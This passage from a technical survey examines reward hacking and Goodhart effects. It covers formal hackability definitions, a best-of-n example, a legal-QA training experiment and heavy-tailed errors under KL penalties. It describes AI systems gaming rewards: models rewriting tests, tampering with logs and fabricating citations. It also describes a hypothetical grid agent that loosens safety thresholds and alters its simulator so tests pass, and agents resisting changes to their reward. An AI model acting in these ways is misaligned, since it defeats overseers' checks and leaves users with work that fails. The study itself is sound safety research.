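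Causal Goodhart occurs when someone changes the measure in a way that does not advance the goal. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022), an early study of language models optimised against reward models, uses answer length as an example. Informative answers tend to be both good and long, so a reward model may learn to give longer answers higher scores. Optimising against it then produces longer answers that are no better. (DeepSeek's check that preferred answers were not generally longer removes this particular correlation from the training data.) In the most direct version, someone changes the measure itself, like a teacher who raises students' grades without teaching them anything.

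Adversarial Goodhart involves another agent with different goals. Manheim and Garrabrant retell the story, possibly a legend, that the British authorities in colonial India offered a reward for dead cobras and people responded by breeding cobras. The dirt-dumping robot similarly supplies the dirt it is rewarded for collecting. In Manheim and Garrabrant's model of this "cobra effect", the agent changes something that affects the measure but was constant or unnoticed when the regulator chose the measure. In the robot's case, this is the amount of dirt put back, which someone watching ordinary cleaners would have had no reason to record. The robot can also end up dumping dirt without having goals of its own, if training happens to produce that behavior.

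*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* describes adversarial effects as unlikely in its experiments, because the models of 2022 were not powerful enough to manipulate a proxy deliberately. It includes a warning that its results might stop holding once models could do this.

### Missing features and bad measurements

If a failure would remain even with perfect measurement of every feature the designers had in mind, the reward lacks a feature. Otherwise, the fault is in the measurement. The dumping robot would still dump its dirt under a perfect dustbag scale, and a driving reward that omits passenger comfort would still ignore it. A perfect sensor would end the use of the rug and remove the noise behind regressional Goodhart. In the traffic simulator, the average speed is already exact, but the reward doesn't measure how long people take to get to work.

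Wang and colleagues sort reward hacking in language models into four levels by what the model exploits. At the feature level, a model pads its answers or flatters the user. At the evaluator level, it exploits a judge's blind spots, and at the environment level, it rewrites the tests or interferes with the logs. Most of these exploits work because the reward measures the intended goal badly. The developers wanted to reward quality or working code, and a perfect judge or a complete set of tests that the model couldn't alter would have done so. The representation level includes fabricated reasoning that ends in a correct answer, which is possible because the reward leaves out sound reasoning.

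The distinction between a missing feature and a badly measured one depends on how one describes the feature. If Osei's sensor was only supposed to count cells that don't look dirty, it works perfectly, and the reward lacks a feature for cleanliness. The distinction is still useful because the remedies differ. A missing feature requires another term in the reward, which must also be measured, while a bad measurement requires a better instrument. The distinction also shows that not every failure comes from the reward being simple, since even a reward model with billions of parameters can measure quality badly.

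### Hackable pairs of reward functions

How much can a reward leave out before optimising it becomes dangerous? Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, answer a strict version of this question. Let $J_1(\pi)$ and $J_2(\pi)$ be the expected returns of a policy $\pi$ under two reward functions. The pair of reward functions is hackable relative to a set of policies $\Pi$ if the set contains two policies $\pi$ and $\pi'$ such that

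$$J_1(\pi) < J_1(\pi') \quad \text{and} \quad J_2(\pi) > J_2(\pi').$$

If the first reward is the proxy and the second is the true reward, switching from $\pi$ to $\pi'$ raises the proxy return and lowers the true return. If no such switch exists, the pair is unhackable. An unhackable proxy may still give the same return to two policies that differ in true return.

Their example is a robot that can clean any combination of an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, which gives it eight policies. The true reward is one point per room cleaned. A proxy that rewards only the attic and the bedroom is unhackable, because any increase in the proxy adds at least one point of true reward, and skipping the kitchen loses at most one. A proxy that rewards only the attic is hackable, because it ranks cleaning the attic, worth one point, above cleaning the other two rooms, worth two. A proxy can also ignore some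 differences in value between rooms and remain unhackable. If the attic is worth 1 point, the bedroom 1.5 and the kitchen 2, a proxy that gives one point per room is unhackable. If the kitchen is worth 3, the same proxy is hackable, because it ranks cleaning the attic and bedroom, worth 2.5 points together, above cleaning the kitchen.

Skalse and colleagues suggest as an intuition that omissions are fine if everything the proxy omits matters less in total than any single thing it includes. This holds when the included rooms are equally valuable but can fail otherwise. Suppose the attic is worth 2 points, the bedroom 3 and the kitchen 1.5, and the proxy omits only the kitchen. The proxy ranks the bedroom alone above the attic and kitchen together, although the attic and kitchen are worth more, at 3.5 points.

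The harmless proxies in this example are harmless only because the robot has just eight policies. Suppose it can also act at random, and that, as before, each room is worth one point and the proxy leaves out the kitchen. One policy cleans the attic with probability 0.6 and does nothing else. Another cleans the attic with probability 0.5 and always cleans the kitchen. The first policy has the higher proxy return, 0.6 to 0.5, but its true return is 0.6, compared with 1.5 for the second.

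The main theorem shows that in any finite environment, if $\Pi$ contains all policies, including those that choose actions at random, a pair of reward functions is unhackable only if they rank all the policies identically or one of them gives every policy the same return. Neither exception helps a designer much. A proxy that ranks every policy correctly is as good as the true reward, and a proxy that gives every policy the same return provides no basis for preferring one policy to another.

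The reason is geometric. One can write the return as

$$J_R(\pi) = \sum_{s,a} R(s,a)\, F^{\pi}(s,a),$$

where $F^{\pi}(s,a)$ is the expected discounted number of times that the policy takes action $a$ in state $s$. Each policy is then a point in a space of visit counts, and each reward function has a direction in which its return increases fastest. If one return increases to the north and the other to the north-east, a step to the east and slightly south raises the second and lowers the first. Random policies fill a whole region of the space, so a small step in any direction leads from one available policy to another. With a finite number of policies, only certain jumps are possible, and it may be that none of them raises one return while lowering the other.

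The result therefore depends on which policies are allowed. Skalse and colleagues show that it still holds if we consider only policies within some margin of the best proxy return, or only policies that are nearly deterministic, since these sets also fill a region of policy space. But for any finite set of policies that don't all have the same visit counts, and for any true reward, there is an unhackable proxy that is neither constant nor equivalent to the true reward. The theorem shows only that such a proxy exists, and a designer may well write a different one.

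A language model falls between these cases. It chooses its words at random, but it has far fewer parameters than there are texts it might have to continue, so the policies it can represent don't fill a region of the space of all policies. Skalse and colleagues give examples of infinite sets without such a region, only some of which allow unhackable proxies. They have no complete account of these sets, but still conclude that learned rewards are almost certainly hackable.

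They also define a proxy as a simplification of the true reward if it gives equal value to some policies that the true reward ranks differently, but never reverses a ranking or breaks a tie. With the original eight policies, valuing every room at one point instead of 1, 1.5 and 2 is a simplification. If all the rooms are truly worth one point, a proxy that gives no points for the kitchen is unhackable but isn't a simplification, because it ranks the attic above the kitchen when they are equally valuable. Designers can't always choose which policies to treat as equal. An environment with two states and two actions has four deterministic policies, and for one possible ranking of them, a reward function can make the worst two equal, but none can make the middle two equal without changing the order of the others or making all four equal.

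Skalse and colleagues conclude that if broad human values are the true reward, a reward for a narrow task is a hackable proxy for them, so a designer can't assume that the narrow reward puts none of those values at risk. But hackability requires only that some change of policy would raise the proxy reward and lower the true one, and the researchers admit that their definition is arguably too strict. It also counts changes in the opposite direction, so a dishwashing reward is hackable partly because some policy leaves the dishes dirty and solves climate change. An agent learning to wash dishes is very unlikely to come across that policy, so its existence is no reason to distrust the reward.

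Later work has made the guarantee easier to meet by requiring it to hold for fewer policies. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) proves a pair of rewards unhackable relative to only two policies, a reference policy and the policy optimised for the learned reward. If the proxy return rises from one of these policies to the other, the true reward does not fall. The guarantee does not cover any third policy that further training might find.

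### Proxies that work for ordinary behaviour

Laidlaw and colleagues object that almost no proxy anyone uses could meet the strict standard. Designers choose a proxy because it seems to track the goal in the behaviour they have in mind, such as ordinary driving. The definition in *Correlated Proxies* therefore starts with a base policy that represents this behaviour. A reward function $\tilde R$ counts as a proxy for the true reward $R$ if the two are positively correlated over the states and actions that occur under the base policy:

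$$\rho = E_{\text{base}}\!\left[\frac{\tilde R(s,a) - \tilde m}{\tilde \sigma} \cdot \frac{R(s,a) - m}{\sigma}\right] > 0,$$

where $\tilde m$ and $m$ are the average rewards under the base policy and $\tilde\sigma$ and $\sigma$ are their standard deviations. Reward hacking occurs if optimising such a proxy leads to a lower true return than the base policy's.

Requiring the proxy to correlate with the true reward excludes cases that nobody would call hacking. An agent trained on the true reward with its sign reversed will do terribly, but the reversed reward was never a reasonable proxy. The comparison with the base policy sets a threshold, so a policy with mediocre results doesn't count as hacking if it is still an improvement. The two rewards may differ by any amount in states the base policy never visits. This is realistic, since designers seldom test a reward on behaviour they haven't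 imagined, and these states are also where extremal Goodhart causes harm.

Laidlaw and colleagues tested the definition on traffic control, pandemic policy, blood glucose regulation, a language model trained from human feedback, and a small grid world. In every case, the proxy correlated with the true reward under the base policy, but optimising the proxy led to a lower true reward than the base policy achieved.

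Laidlaw and colleagues also prove that penalizing departures from the base policy can guarantee that true reward improves, and that a stronger correlation between the proxy and true rewards allows a weaker penalty. Developers of language models already use such a penalty, which compares the probabilities that the old and new models give to each action. Laidlaw and colleagues recommend instead comparing the states the two policies reach and the actions they take there, because a small change in an agent's actions can lead it to very different states.

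The drawback of this definition is that it depends heavily on the base policy. If the base policy is bad enough, hardly any result counts as hacking. An agent can also lose most of the improvement it once had over the base policy without counting as hacking.

### Choosing the best of n answers

Gans (2026), in *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms*, imagines a language model that gives one of three answers to a prompt. The example shows how the definitions differ and how a proxy can help at first and do harm later.

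| Answer | Probability | True quality | Proxy reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good | 0.49 | 0.9 | 0.62 |
| Mediocre | 0.49 | 0.6 | 0.48 |
| Rare | 0.02 | 0.4 | 0.64 |

The proxy measures the right thing badly, because it is 60% true quality and 40% a spurious feature that happened to please the judges. The rare answer has the highest possible score on the spurious feature. The fault is easy to miss, since someone who reads 50 random answers has a 36% chance of not seeing the rare one.

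A common way to use a reward without any further training is to sample $n$ answers and keep the one with the highest proxy reward. The larger $n$ is, the greater the optimisation pressure, meaning how strongly the procedure selects for high proxy reward. The rare answer wins if it appears at least once, which has probability $1 - 0.98^n$. The mediocre answer wins only if all $n$ samples are mediocre, which has probability $0.49^n$. The good answer wins in the remaining cases, with probability $0.98^n - 0.49^n$. The expected true quality is therefore

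$$0.4\,(1 - 0.98^n) + 0.9\,(0.98^n - 0.49^n) + 0.6 \cdot 0.49^n = 0.4 + 0.5 \cdot 0.98^n - 0.3 \cdot 0.49^n.$$

For $n = 4$, this is $0.4 + 0.5 \times 0.922 - 0.3 \times 0.058 \approx 0.84$. The same method gives the expected proxy reward.

| Samples | Chance that the rare answer wins | Expected proxy reward | Expected true quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2% | 0.55 | 0.74 |
| 4 | 8% | 0.61 | 0.84 |
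| 10 | 18% | 0.62 | 0.81 |
| 100 | 87% | 0.64 | 0.47 |

A few samples are enough to get rid of most mediocre answers, so quality improves at first, peaking at four samples. Beyond that, more samples mainly give the rare answer more chances to turn up, and from 19 samples onwards the result is worse than taking a single answer at random. The proxy reward rises throughout, so the drop in quality isn't visible from the reward alone.

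In the model's original answers, the proxy and the true quality have a correlation of 0.88, so the proxy easily meets Laidlaw and colleagues' requirement that the two be correlated. By their definition, choosing from ten samples is not reward hacking, because the true quality is 0.81, above the original 0.74. Choosing from a hundred is reward hacking, because the true quality falls below 0.74. By Skalse and colleagues' definition, the pair is hackable if the allowed policies include always giving the good answer and always giving the rare one. If the policies are limited to choosing from one, two, three or four samples, the pair is unhackable, because each extra sample raises both the proxy and the true quality.

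Gans applies the example to training with a penalty for departing from the original model. The best policy under such a penalty multiplies each answer's original probability by $e^{r/\lambda}$ and rescales the results to add up to 1, where $r$ is the answer's proxy reward and $\lambda$ is the strength of the penalty. As $\lambda$ shrinks towards zero, the model gives the rare answer almost every time. With these numbers, true quality falls below the original 0.74 when $\lambda$ is less than about 0.008. The good answer's proxy reward is only 0.02 lower than the rare one's, so a moderate penalty is enough to stop the rare answer from replacing it.

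### What happens when researchers increase the pressure

Skalse and colleagues describe a 2022 study, *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, in which Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt built proxy rewards by hand for several environments. Optimising these proxies led to reward hacking in five of nine settings. In some experiments of this kind, the true reward at first rose with the proxy, then suddenly collapsed while the proxy kept rising, so someone who checked only the early results would have trusted the proxy.

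Such jumps happen partly because agents often haven't found the best policy for their reward, and a better search can find a completely different kind of behaviour. Skalse and colleagues cite a simulated runner called Half-Cheetah, which learned to cartwheel and beat the previous results by so much that it broke the simulator.

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* measured this effect in language models, using a "gold" score to stand in for true quality. As training moved the model further from its starting point, the gold score rose and then fell, while the proxy reward model's score kept rising. Both studies are from 2022 and used much weaker systems than today's.

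Sahoo and Shenk (2026), in *Better Call Reward*, tested what happens when a reward depends on a few features but not on the one that matters. They trained Qwen3-8B, an open language model with 8 billion parameters, on yes/no questions about law. The reward depended only on the number of citations, the number of legal terms and the length of the response, with weights of 1.0, 0.7 and 0.3. They measured each feature relative to the model's typical responses before training and capped it at three standard deviations. For every question, the model wrote eight responses, and the algorithm made those with above-average scores more likely. The researchers then used 320 new questions to compare the model before and after training.

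| | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Citations per response | 0.06 | 0.61 |
| Legal terms per response | 0.09 | 1.08 |
| Words per response | 107 | 193 |
| Responses with a yes/no answer in the required format | 90.0% | 10.9% |
| Correct, out of all questions | 50.0% | 7.2% |
| Correct, out of those answered | 55.6% | 65.7% |

The model mostly stopped giving answers. It was instructed to put its answer at the end of a response of at most 256 tokens. But the reward increased with length up to about 308 words, so responses grew until they hit the limit and the answer no longer fit. Sahoo and Shenk can't tell whether the model also learned to avoid committing to an answer, which a test with a higher limit could settle. The last row of the table is based on about 35 answers, so it is weak evidence that the model kept its legal ability. That ability was slight to begin with,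 since guessing would also have got about half the questions right.

Accuracy fell without rising first, at least at the checkpoints the researchers measured. On a smaller set of 84 questions, it was 50% after 15 of the 476 training steps, 44% after 30 and 33% after 45. In Gans's example, the proxy is useful at first because true quality is part of what it rewards, but this reward didn't include quality at all, so there was nothing in it to improve accuracy early in training.

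The experiment involved one small model, one training run and a reward designed to fail, so it can't be used to estimate how often the most capable current models hack the rewards their developers use. It does show both faults in a single reward. The program counted text formatted as a citation without checking that the case existed. In a sample of the trained model's responses, the researchers found 12 case names, all of which passed a format check. The most common, "Boxx v. Long", appeared five times, which they take as a sign that the model was repeating a memorised pattern. Looking up each case in a legal database would fix the measurement, but a model trained on the corrected reward could cite real cases and still never answer the question.

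The reward needs a feature for correctness, and that feature needs enough weight. Sahoo and Shenk estimate that a bare "Answer: Yes" scores about −1.1 under the original reward, while a typical response late in training, which is long, legal-sounding text without an answer, scores about 1.0. With a one-point bonus for correctness, a short correct answer would still score lower than the long response, so the bonus has to exceed roughly two points.

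## How bad optimising a proxy can get in theory

The legal model in Sahoo and Shenk's experiment lost most of its accuracy because its reward ignored correctness. Some theorems describe far larger losses, or losses that no fixed bonus would repair. These theorems fall into three groups, covering proxies that omit something people value, proxies that carry too little information about people's values, and proxies with occasional enormous errors.

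### Two attributes and one budget

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell describe the world as a list of attributes, and people always want more of each. A constraint makes the attributes compete for the same resources, and each attribute has a minimum value. The robot's proxy also increases with every attribute it includes, but it omits at least one. The robot keeps increasing the proxy until it reaches or approaches the highest feasible value.

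Suppose people value the cleanliness of a house, $x$, and the condition of its furniture, $y$. Scrubbing wears out the furniture, so $x + y$ can be at most 4. Let people's utility be

$$U = 2 - 2^{-x} - 2^{-y}.$$

Each extra unit of an attribute adds half as much value as the one before, so each further unit lost reduces value by twice as much as the one before. The proxy is $x$ alone, and the house starts at $x = 1$, $y = 3$.

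| Cleanliness (proxy) | Furniture | Utility |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 1.38 |
| 2 | 2 | 1.50 |
| 3 | 1 | 1.38 |
| 4 | 0 | 0.94 |
| 6 | −2 | −2.02 |
| 10 | −6 | −62.00 |

The robot helps at first, because the house needed cleaning more than the furniture needed protecting. Past $x = 3$, the house is worse off than at the start. The final utility depends on the lowest value the furniture's condition can take. If that value is 0, utility ends at 0.94, but if it is −6, utility ends at −62.

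The main theorem generalises this to any incomplete proxy, any attribute it omits and any level of utility, however low. If that attribute's floor is low enough, the robot eventually pushes utility down to that level or below. The theorem requires that, for every level of utility, the feasible states at least that good form a closed and bounded set. Roughly, this means that a big enough change in any direction must be either impossible or bad.

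Among the feasible states with utility of at least some threshold, such as 0, one has the highest proxy value. In the house, that value is a cleanliness of about 4.98. Every feasible state above that value has negative utility. The robot can reach such a state by taking a little more from the furniture, if the floor allows it, and using the freed resources for cleaning. A robot that approaches the overall maximum of the proxy must therefore end up in states with negative utility.

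The result depends on diminishing returns. If utility were $x + y$, each added unit of cleanliness would make up for a lost unit of furniture, and utility would stay at 4 however much the robot cleaned. The result also depends on the shared budget, since a robot that could clean without wearing out the furniture would have no reason to damage it. In Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's own example, a recommender system must divide users' limited attention among advertising revenue, quality of engagement, diversity of content and the well-being of the community. They tried every pair of these as the proxy, and utility always ended below its starting level.

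A proxy need not be simple for the theorem to apply. One that includes 999 of 1,000 attributes meets the conditions as well as one that includes a single attribute. Adding attributes to the proxy helps only if those still missing cannot fall far or do not compete with the included ones. But the theorem also requires that the proxy always reward a further increase. It therefore doesn't cover a reward of one point for passing a test, because an agent that reliably passes has nothing more to gain.

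Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also show how to avoid the result. If the robot must leave the omitted attributes unchanged, a suitable proxy rises only when utility does. In the example, though, the budget is already used up, so the robot could not do anything. It would also have to know which attributes to leave alone, and the problem arose because the designers failed to list them.

The other remedy is to update the proxy. The designers reward whichever attributes currently add the most utility per unit of resources. At the start, that is cleanliness, whose marginal value is four times that of the furniture. At $x = 2$ the marginal values are equal, so the designers stop the robot. The guarantee requires the robot to change the world slowly compared with the updates and never to waste resources. Without the second condition, a robot might wreck the furniture for a tiny gain in cleanliness,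 and the policy with the best worst case is to switch it off immediately.

### How many bits a safe proxy needs

*Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, by Marklund and colleagues, measures how much a proxy contains instead of counting what it omits. In its model, a policy leads to an outcome, such as the entire future record of a company's software. The true reward $r^*$ gives each outcome a number between −1 and 1, regardless of how the outcome came about. The agent knows exactly how its environment works and chooses the policy with the highest expected proxy reward $\hat r$. The designers must choose the proxy without knowing the environment.

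By their definition, a proxy causes catastrophe if the expected true reward falls below a threshold $V^\dagger$ set between two benchmarks. The first, the "contemporary value", is the best expected true reward of a policy chosen with no information about the environment or people's preferences. For a coding agent at an electricity company, this is the value of the grid as people run it now, because an agent acting at random would struggle to get even one code change accepted and so could do little damage. The second, the "primordial value", is the best that a fully informed agent can be expected to achieve by maximising a reward function that contains no information about the true one. An example of such an agent is a superintelligent robot that rearranges the world to get a high score from an untrained neural network.

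The argument relies on the premise that the primordial value is much lower than the contemporary value. Marklund and colleagues support this premise with examples like the robot, but their theorem does not prove it.

They measure the content of the proxy by the mutual information $I(r^*; \hat r)$, which is how many bits of uncertainty about the true reward disappear once one knows the proxy. If the designers convey their preferences in a message of $k$ bits, such as code or a set of human judgements, then $k$ is at least $I(r^*; \hat r)$. The theorem states that a proxy that avoids catastrophe must satisfy

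$$I(r^*; \hat r) \;\ge\; \frac{1}{p}\; D\!\left(V^\dagger \,\Big\|\, \bar V + \tfrac{\bar\sigma}{2}\right), \qquad D(a\|b) = a \log_2\frac{a}{b} + (1-a)\log_2\frac{1-a}{1-b}.$$

Here $\bar V$ is the primordial value and $\bar\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the true reward in that case. An agent that tries to bring about a particular outcome has some probability of success, averaged over possible environments, and $p$ is the highest such probability for any outcome.

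Suppose every outcome is either safe, with a true reward of 1, or unsafe, with a true reward of 0. One outcome in a thousand is safe, each is attainable in one environment in a million, and the threshold is 0.9. In this case the term with $\bar\sigma$ drops out, and $D(0.9 \,\|\, 0.001)$ is about 8.5 bits. Multiplying by a million gives 8.5 million bits, or about one megabyte.

The multiplication is needed because the designers don't know which outcomes will be attainable. If all the outcomes are sorted at random into a million groups, and only one group is attainable in the actual environment, the agent will choose the outcome in that group with the highest proxy reward. Since any group could be the attainable one, the outcome with the highest proxy reward must be safe in nearly every group. Ensuring this for one group takes about 8.5 bits, and because the groups are independent, the bits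 add up.

A megabyte of information is easy to supply, but Marklund and colleagues suggest far larger figures for the coding agent, perhaps terabytes to identify one safe outcome and millions or billions of such outcomes to cover every contingency. A reward model with a trillion 16-bit parameters holds at most two terabytes. But identifying one safe outcome would take a terabyte only if safe outcomes were rarer than one in $2^{8\text{ trillion}}$. That is conceivable, since most possible records of a computer's future are gibberish, though a short rule requiring intelligible logs would exclude most of the gibberish.

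The theorem rules out such shortcuts by assuming that the true rewards of different outcomes are independent. Knowing that people like a clean floor next to a red sofa then wouldn't help predict whether they like one next to a blue sofa. Nobody's preferences are like this, and Marklund and colleagues acknowledge the limitation. They also prove a second version, in which outcomes are grouped into known cells. The true reward is the same throughout a cell and independent between cells, and $p$ now refers to reaching any outcome in a cell.

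Whether the number of bits stays large now depends on how attainability varies within a cell. Suppose each cell contains ten million outcomes, and each outcome is attainable in one environment in a million, independently of the others. Then nearly every cell contains something attainable, and the multiplier falls from a million to about one. Marklund and colleagues avoid this by assuming that the outcomes in a cell are either all attainable or all unattainable, which leaves the multiplier unchanged. They don't test whether similar outcomes are similarly attainable in the real world, though this may well be true.

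The multiplier also can't exceed the number of cells, because some cell always occurs. If the true reward depended only on ten yes/no features, there would be at most 1,024 cells, and the designers could describe a yes/no true reward completely in 1,024 bits. The theorem is therefore a serious obstacle only if human preferences contain an enormous number of distinctions that can't be inferred from one another. People care about many things, but they also generalise well about what others want, which would be impossible if those distinctions were independent.

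### Few bits and limited optimisation

Marklund and colleagues also prove a more hopeful result, which they call Goldilocks' law. Start with the best policies available without any information, choosing among them at random. Instead of maximising the proxy outright, the agent maximises

$$\lambda \times \text{expected proxy reward} - \text{distance from the starting mixture}.$$

A larger $\lambda$ means more optimisation pressure. No matter how few bits the proxy is allowed to carry, there is some proxy and some $\lambda > 0$ for which the agent does better than the contemporary value. This requires only that the starting policies sometimes differ in true value, since otherwise choosing between them would gain nothing.

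In the proof, the proxy is the true reward multiplied by a small number $\eta$, plus random noise. The smaller $\eta$ is, the fewer bits of information the proxy carries about the true reward. Raising $\lambda$ slightly above zero shifts probability towards policies with higher proxy reward, and these have higher true reward on average because the noise is unrelated to the true reward. Suppose two starting policies are worth 0.4 and 0.6, and nobody knows which is which. For small $\lambda$, the expected value rises from 0.5 by about $0.01\,\eta\lambda$.

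With $\eta = 0.1$, the gain is only 0.001 per unit of $\lambda$. The theorem also doesn't establish how far designers can safely increase $\lambda$. More importantly, it guarantees that some useful proxy exists, and that proxy is a noisy copy of the true reward. A hand-written reward may have errors that systematically favour bad policies, and then even slight optimisation could do harm. For those cases, the relevant condition is Laidlaw and colleagues' requirement of positive correlation under the base policy.

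### When the error has a heavy tail

The third family of results concerns how often a proxy makes very large errors. The proxy is again $M = G + \varepsilon$, where $G$ is the goal and $\varepsilon$ is the error. The error is heavy-tailed if the probability of an error above $x$ shrinks more slowly than any exponential function $e^{-tx}$ with $t > 0$ as $x$ grows. For example, an error that exceeds $x$ with probability $1/x^2$ is heavy-tailed, while a normally distributed error is light-tailed.

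*Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) studies what happens when someone keeps only candidates whose proxy score is above a threshold and then raises the threshold. The table gives the average of $G$ among the selected candidates when $G$ is normal with mean 0 and variance 1 and the error is independent of $G$. It compares a normal error with variance 1 to the heavy-tailed error just described, which is always at least 1.

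| Threshold for the proxy score | Normal error | Heavy-tailed error |
|---|---|---|
| No selection | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | 1.75 | 0.84 |
| 10 | 5.10 | 0.21 |
| 100 | 50.01 | 0.02 |

With a heavy-tailed error, a candidate who scores 100 is almost certainly ordinary, with an error of about 100, because a candidate who is truly dozens of standard deviations above average is vastly less likely. With a normal error, extreme scores require extreme values of both true quality and error, so harder selection keeps finding better candidates. The theorems that generalise the two columns both assume that the error is independent of the goal. The theorem for heavy-tailed errors also requires the goal to have a sufficiently lighter tail than the error, and the one for light-tailed errors requires that there be no upper limit to how good a candidate can be.

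The name "catastrophic Goodhart" is misleading, because in these results strong selection ends up no better than no selection, which wastes effort but isn't a disaster. An error that is independent of the goal can never make selection worse than choosing at random, since a candidate with a higher $G$ always has at least as good a chance of passing the threshold as one with a lower $G$. Selection can do worse than that only if the error depends on the goal, so that candidates score well because they sacrifice something people value, as in the wrecked furniture example.

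Maier, Maier and David (2025), in *Take Goodhart Seriously*, summarise related results by El-Mhamdi, Hoang and Majka. If the goal has a heavier tail than the proxy's error, optimising the proxy remains useful. As the error's tail gets heavier relative to the goal's, optimisation first becomes useless and then harmful, and in some cases the expected value of the goal falls without limit. Maier and colleagues consider the harmful case a plausible default for general-purpose AI. They argue that developers need to limit optimisation because nobody can write down the true goal, and so nobody can tell in advance where optimisation will start to do harm. But not knowing how heavy a tail is isn't evidence that it is heavy. Developers can also check for a decline during training, as long as the first failures are visible and reversible.

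Kwa and colleagues tested two open reward models, with about 1.4 billion and 7 billion parameters. On 16,000 responses written by a chat model, the larger model's scores looked roughly normally distributed. On random strings of text, the smaller model's scores did too, but the larger model's were ambiguous. A targeted search for high-scoring text found nothing extreme enough to cause the failure. These were small models in 2024, and the search covered a tiny part of more than $10^{2000}$ possible texts, so the result is weak evidence about the reward models in use now.

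Light tails don't guarantee safety either. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* found that quality fell under strong optimisation, and Kwa and colleagues suspect that the errors there depended on quality. Suppose again that $G$ is normal with variance 1, and that the proxy is exact except when $G$ lies between −1 and 1, where it has a normal error with variance 4. This proxy is right on average at every level of quality. Yet the highest scores come almost entirely from mediocre candidates with lucky errors, so the average true quality of the winners approaches 1 and never goes far above it under strong selection. (Kwa and colleagues give the limit as 0, but among the mediocre candidates, the threshold favours those closest to 1.)

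### What a penalty can and cannot prevent

The usual penalty for departing from the starting model is proportional to the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence,

$$D_{\text{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_0) = \sum_y \pi(y) \ln \frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_0(y)},$$

where $\pi(y)$ and $\pi_0(y)$ are the probabilities that the new and old models give to response $y$. Kwa and colleagues prove that if the old model's proxy scores have a heavy tail, some policies have an arbitrarily high expected proxy reward and an arbitrarily small divergence.

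Suppose the old model's responses score above $t$ with probability $1/t^2$. If the new model gives responses that score above 1,000 one time in a hundred, and otherwise behaves like the old model, the average score rises by about 20 and the divergence from the old model is 0.08. If it instead gives responses that score above a million one time in 100,000, the average score again rises by about 20, but the divergence is only 0.00015. If the old model's scores had the light tail $e^{-t}$, each of these changes would raise the average score by 10 and produce a divergence of about 10.

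Such a model has learned almost nothing useful, since 99,999 of every 100,000 responses are as good as before. But its average quality has not fallen much either. If the true quality of every response lies between 0 and 1, a standard inequality limits the change in average quality to $\sqrt{D_{\text{KL}}/2}$, which is less than 0.01 for the second policy. A small divergence therefore prevents a large drop in average quality, but not rare disasters. At a million responses a day, this model would give about ten extreme responses, and we could not tell from the average how much harm they did.

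The theorem shows only that these policies exist. Kwa and colleagues think training with a fixed penalty is more likely to raise both the reward and the divergence, which could also improve true quality. They expect more trouble when developers adjust the penalty to keep the divergence near a target. They also prove that if the goal and the error are independent and have light tails, and quality has no upper limit, weakening the penalty raises true quality without limit.

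A bounded reward avoids the heavy-tail problem. If a correct answer earns 1 and a wrong one 0, no response can earn more than 1, so the simplest verifiable rewards are safer in this respect than an unbounded score. But limiting the reward doesn't limit the harm. Kwa and colleagues give the example of a trading agent whose reward counts profits and losses only up to some maximum. Beyond that maximum, the agent has no reason to prefer a large loss to a ruinous one.

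### A stubbed toe and a burnt house

Some researchers argue that a slightly wrong utility function need not lead a powerful optimiser to disaster. Suppose a function gives 1 to acceptable histories of the world and 0 to the rest, except that it mistakenly gives 1 to a history in which someone needlessly stubs a toe. The worst that maximising this slightly wrong function can do is cause a stubbed toe.

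Suppose the proxy differs from the true reward by at most $\delta$ for every outcome. The outcome with the highest proxy reward then has a true reward within $2\delta$ of the best possible, since the proxy can be at most $\delta$ too high for that outcome and at most $\delta$ too low for the best one. This holds however strong the optimiser is, so a catastrophe requires a large error about some outcome that the agent can reach. One such error can be enough. If the single mistaken 1 in the example belongs to a history in which the house burns down, that history becomes optimal, though the agent might still choose a harmless one if many histories are tied at 1.

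Errors in simple rewards are seldom as isolated as the stubbed toe, because every history with the same features earns the same reward. If the reward is for the absence of visible dirt, a clean house, a house with dirt under the rugs and a house that has burnt down and been swept away all earn the same amount. By leaving out a feature, the designers make both the small mistake about the rugs and the huge one about the fire. The stubbed toe is therefore a good reply to the claim that any error is fatal, but it doesn't show that errors in simple rewards are harmless.

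The largest error that matters depends on what the agent can do. An agent that controls the computer running a unit test can reach many more outcomes that earn the point than a program that can only return a list.

### How closely real training fits the assumptions

Of the assumptions in these arguments, full optimisation matches actual training least well. Developers stop training after a limited number of steps and often keep the model near its starting point, and Marklund and colleagues describe both practices as ways of constraining capability. They add that developers usually deploy models with fixed parameters, and that these models aren't explicitly maximising any reward once deployed. Maier and colleagues argue that training almost never achieves the best possible reward, because network capacity, data and computing power are all limited. They treat this shortfall as a further source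 of error, but it also weakens any argument that assumes the agent finds the proxy's maximum.

Still, optimising a proxy can do harm long before the proxy reaches its maximum. The house was worse off than at the start once cleanliness passed 3, though the robot could have gone on to 10. Full optimisation matters for the claims that the damage is unavoidable and can be arbitrarily large. An agent causes a smaller loss once it goes past the point where the trade stops being worthwhile.

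The assumption of unbounded action fits some systems better than others. In Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's model, the omitted attribute must be able to fall very far, and in the specification-length theorem, the agent must be able to reach outcomes far worse than today's. A model that only answers mathematics questions during training, with no other access to the world, meets neither condition. A coding agent that controls a power grid might meet both. In Marklund and colleagues' example, such an agent is rewarded for reducing outages and passing simulation tests. It loosens the safety thresholds that trigger protective shutdowns, then alters the simulator so that the tests still pass.

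Both of these models fix the proxy in advance, but developers revise their rewards, as the surveys of trial-and-error design showed. Revision works well for failures that people notice and can reverse, such as a model that stops answering questions. It helps less with a loosened safety threshold that causes no trouble until the grid fails, and it doesn't help if the agent can stop people from changing its reward. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell state that their guarantee for updated proxies holds only if the robot leaves people able to make the update.

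## The power-seeking theorems and what they count

People can revise a proxy only as long as the agent lets them. Stephen Omohundro (2008) and Nick Bostrom (2012), the most prominent advocates of instrumental convergence, argued that a capable agent would usually have reason to resist, because it is less likely to achieve a goal if people change that goal. Bostrom also argued that survival, self-improvement and resources would help with "a wide range of goals". That phrase is vague until someone decides how to count goals, and Turner and colleagues proposed a way to do so.

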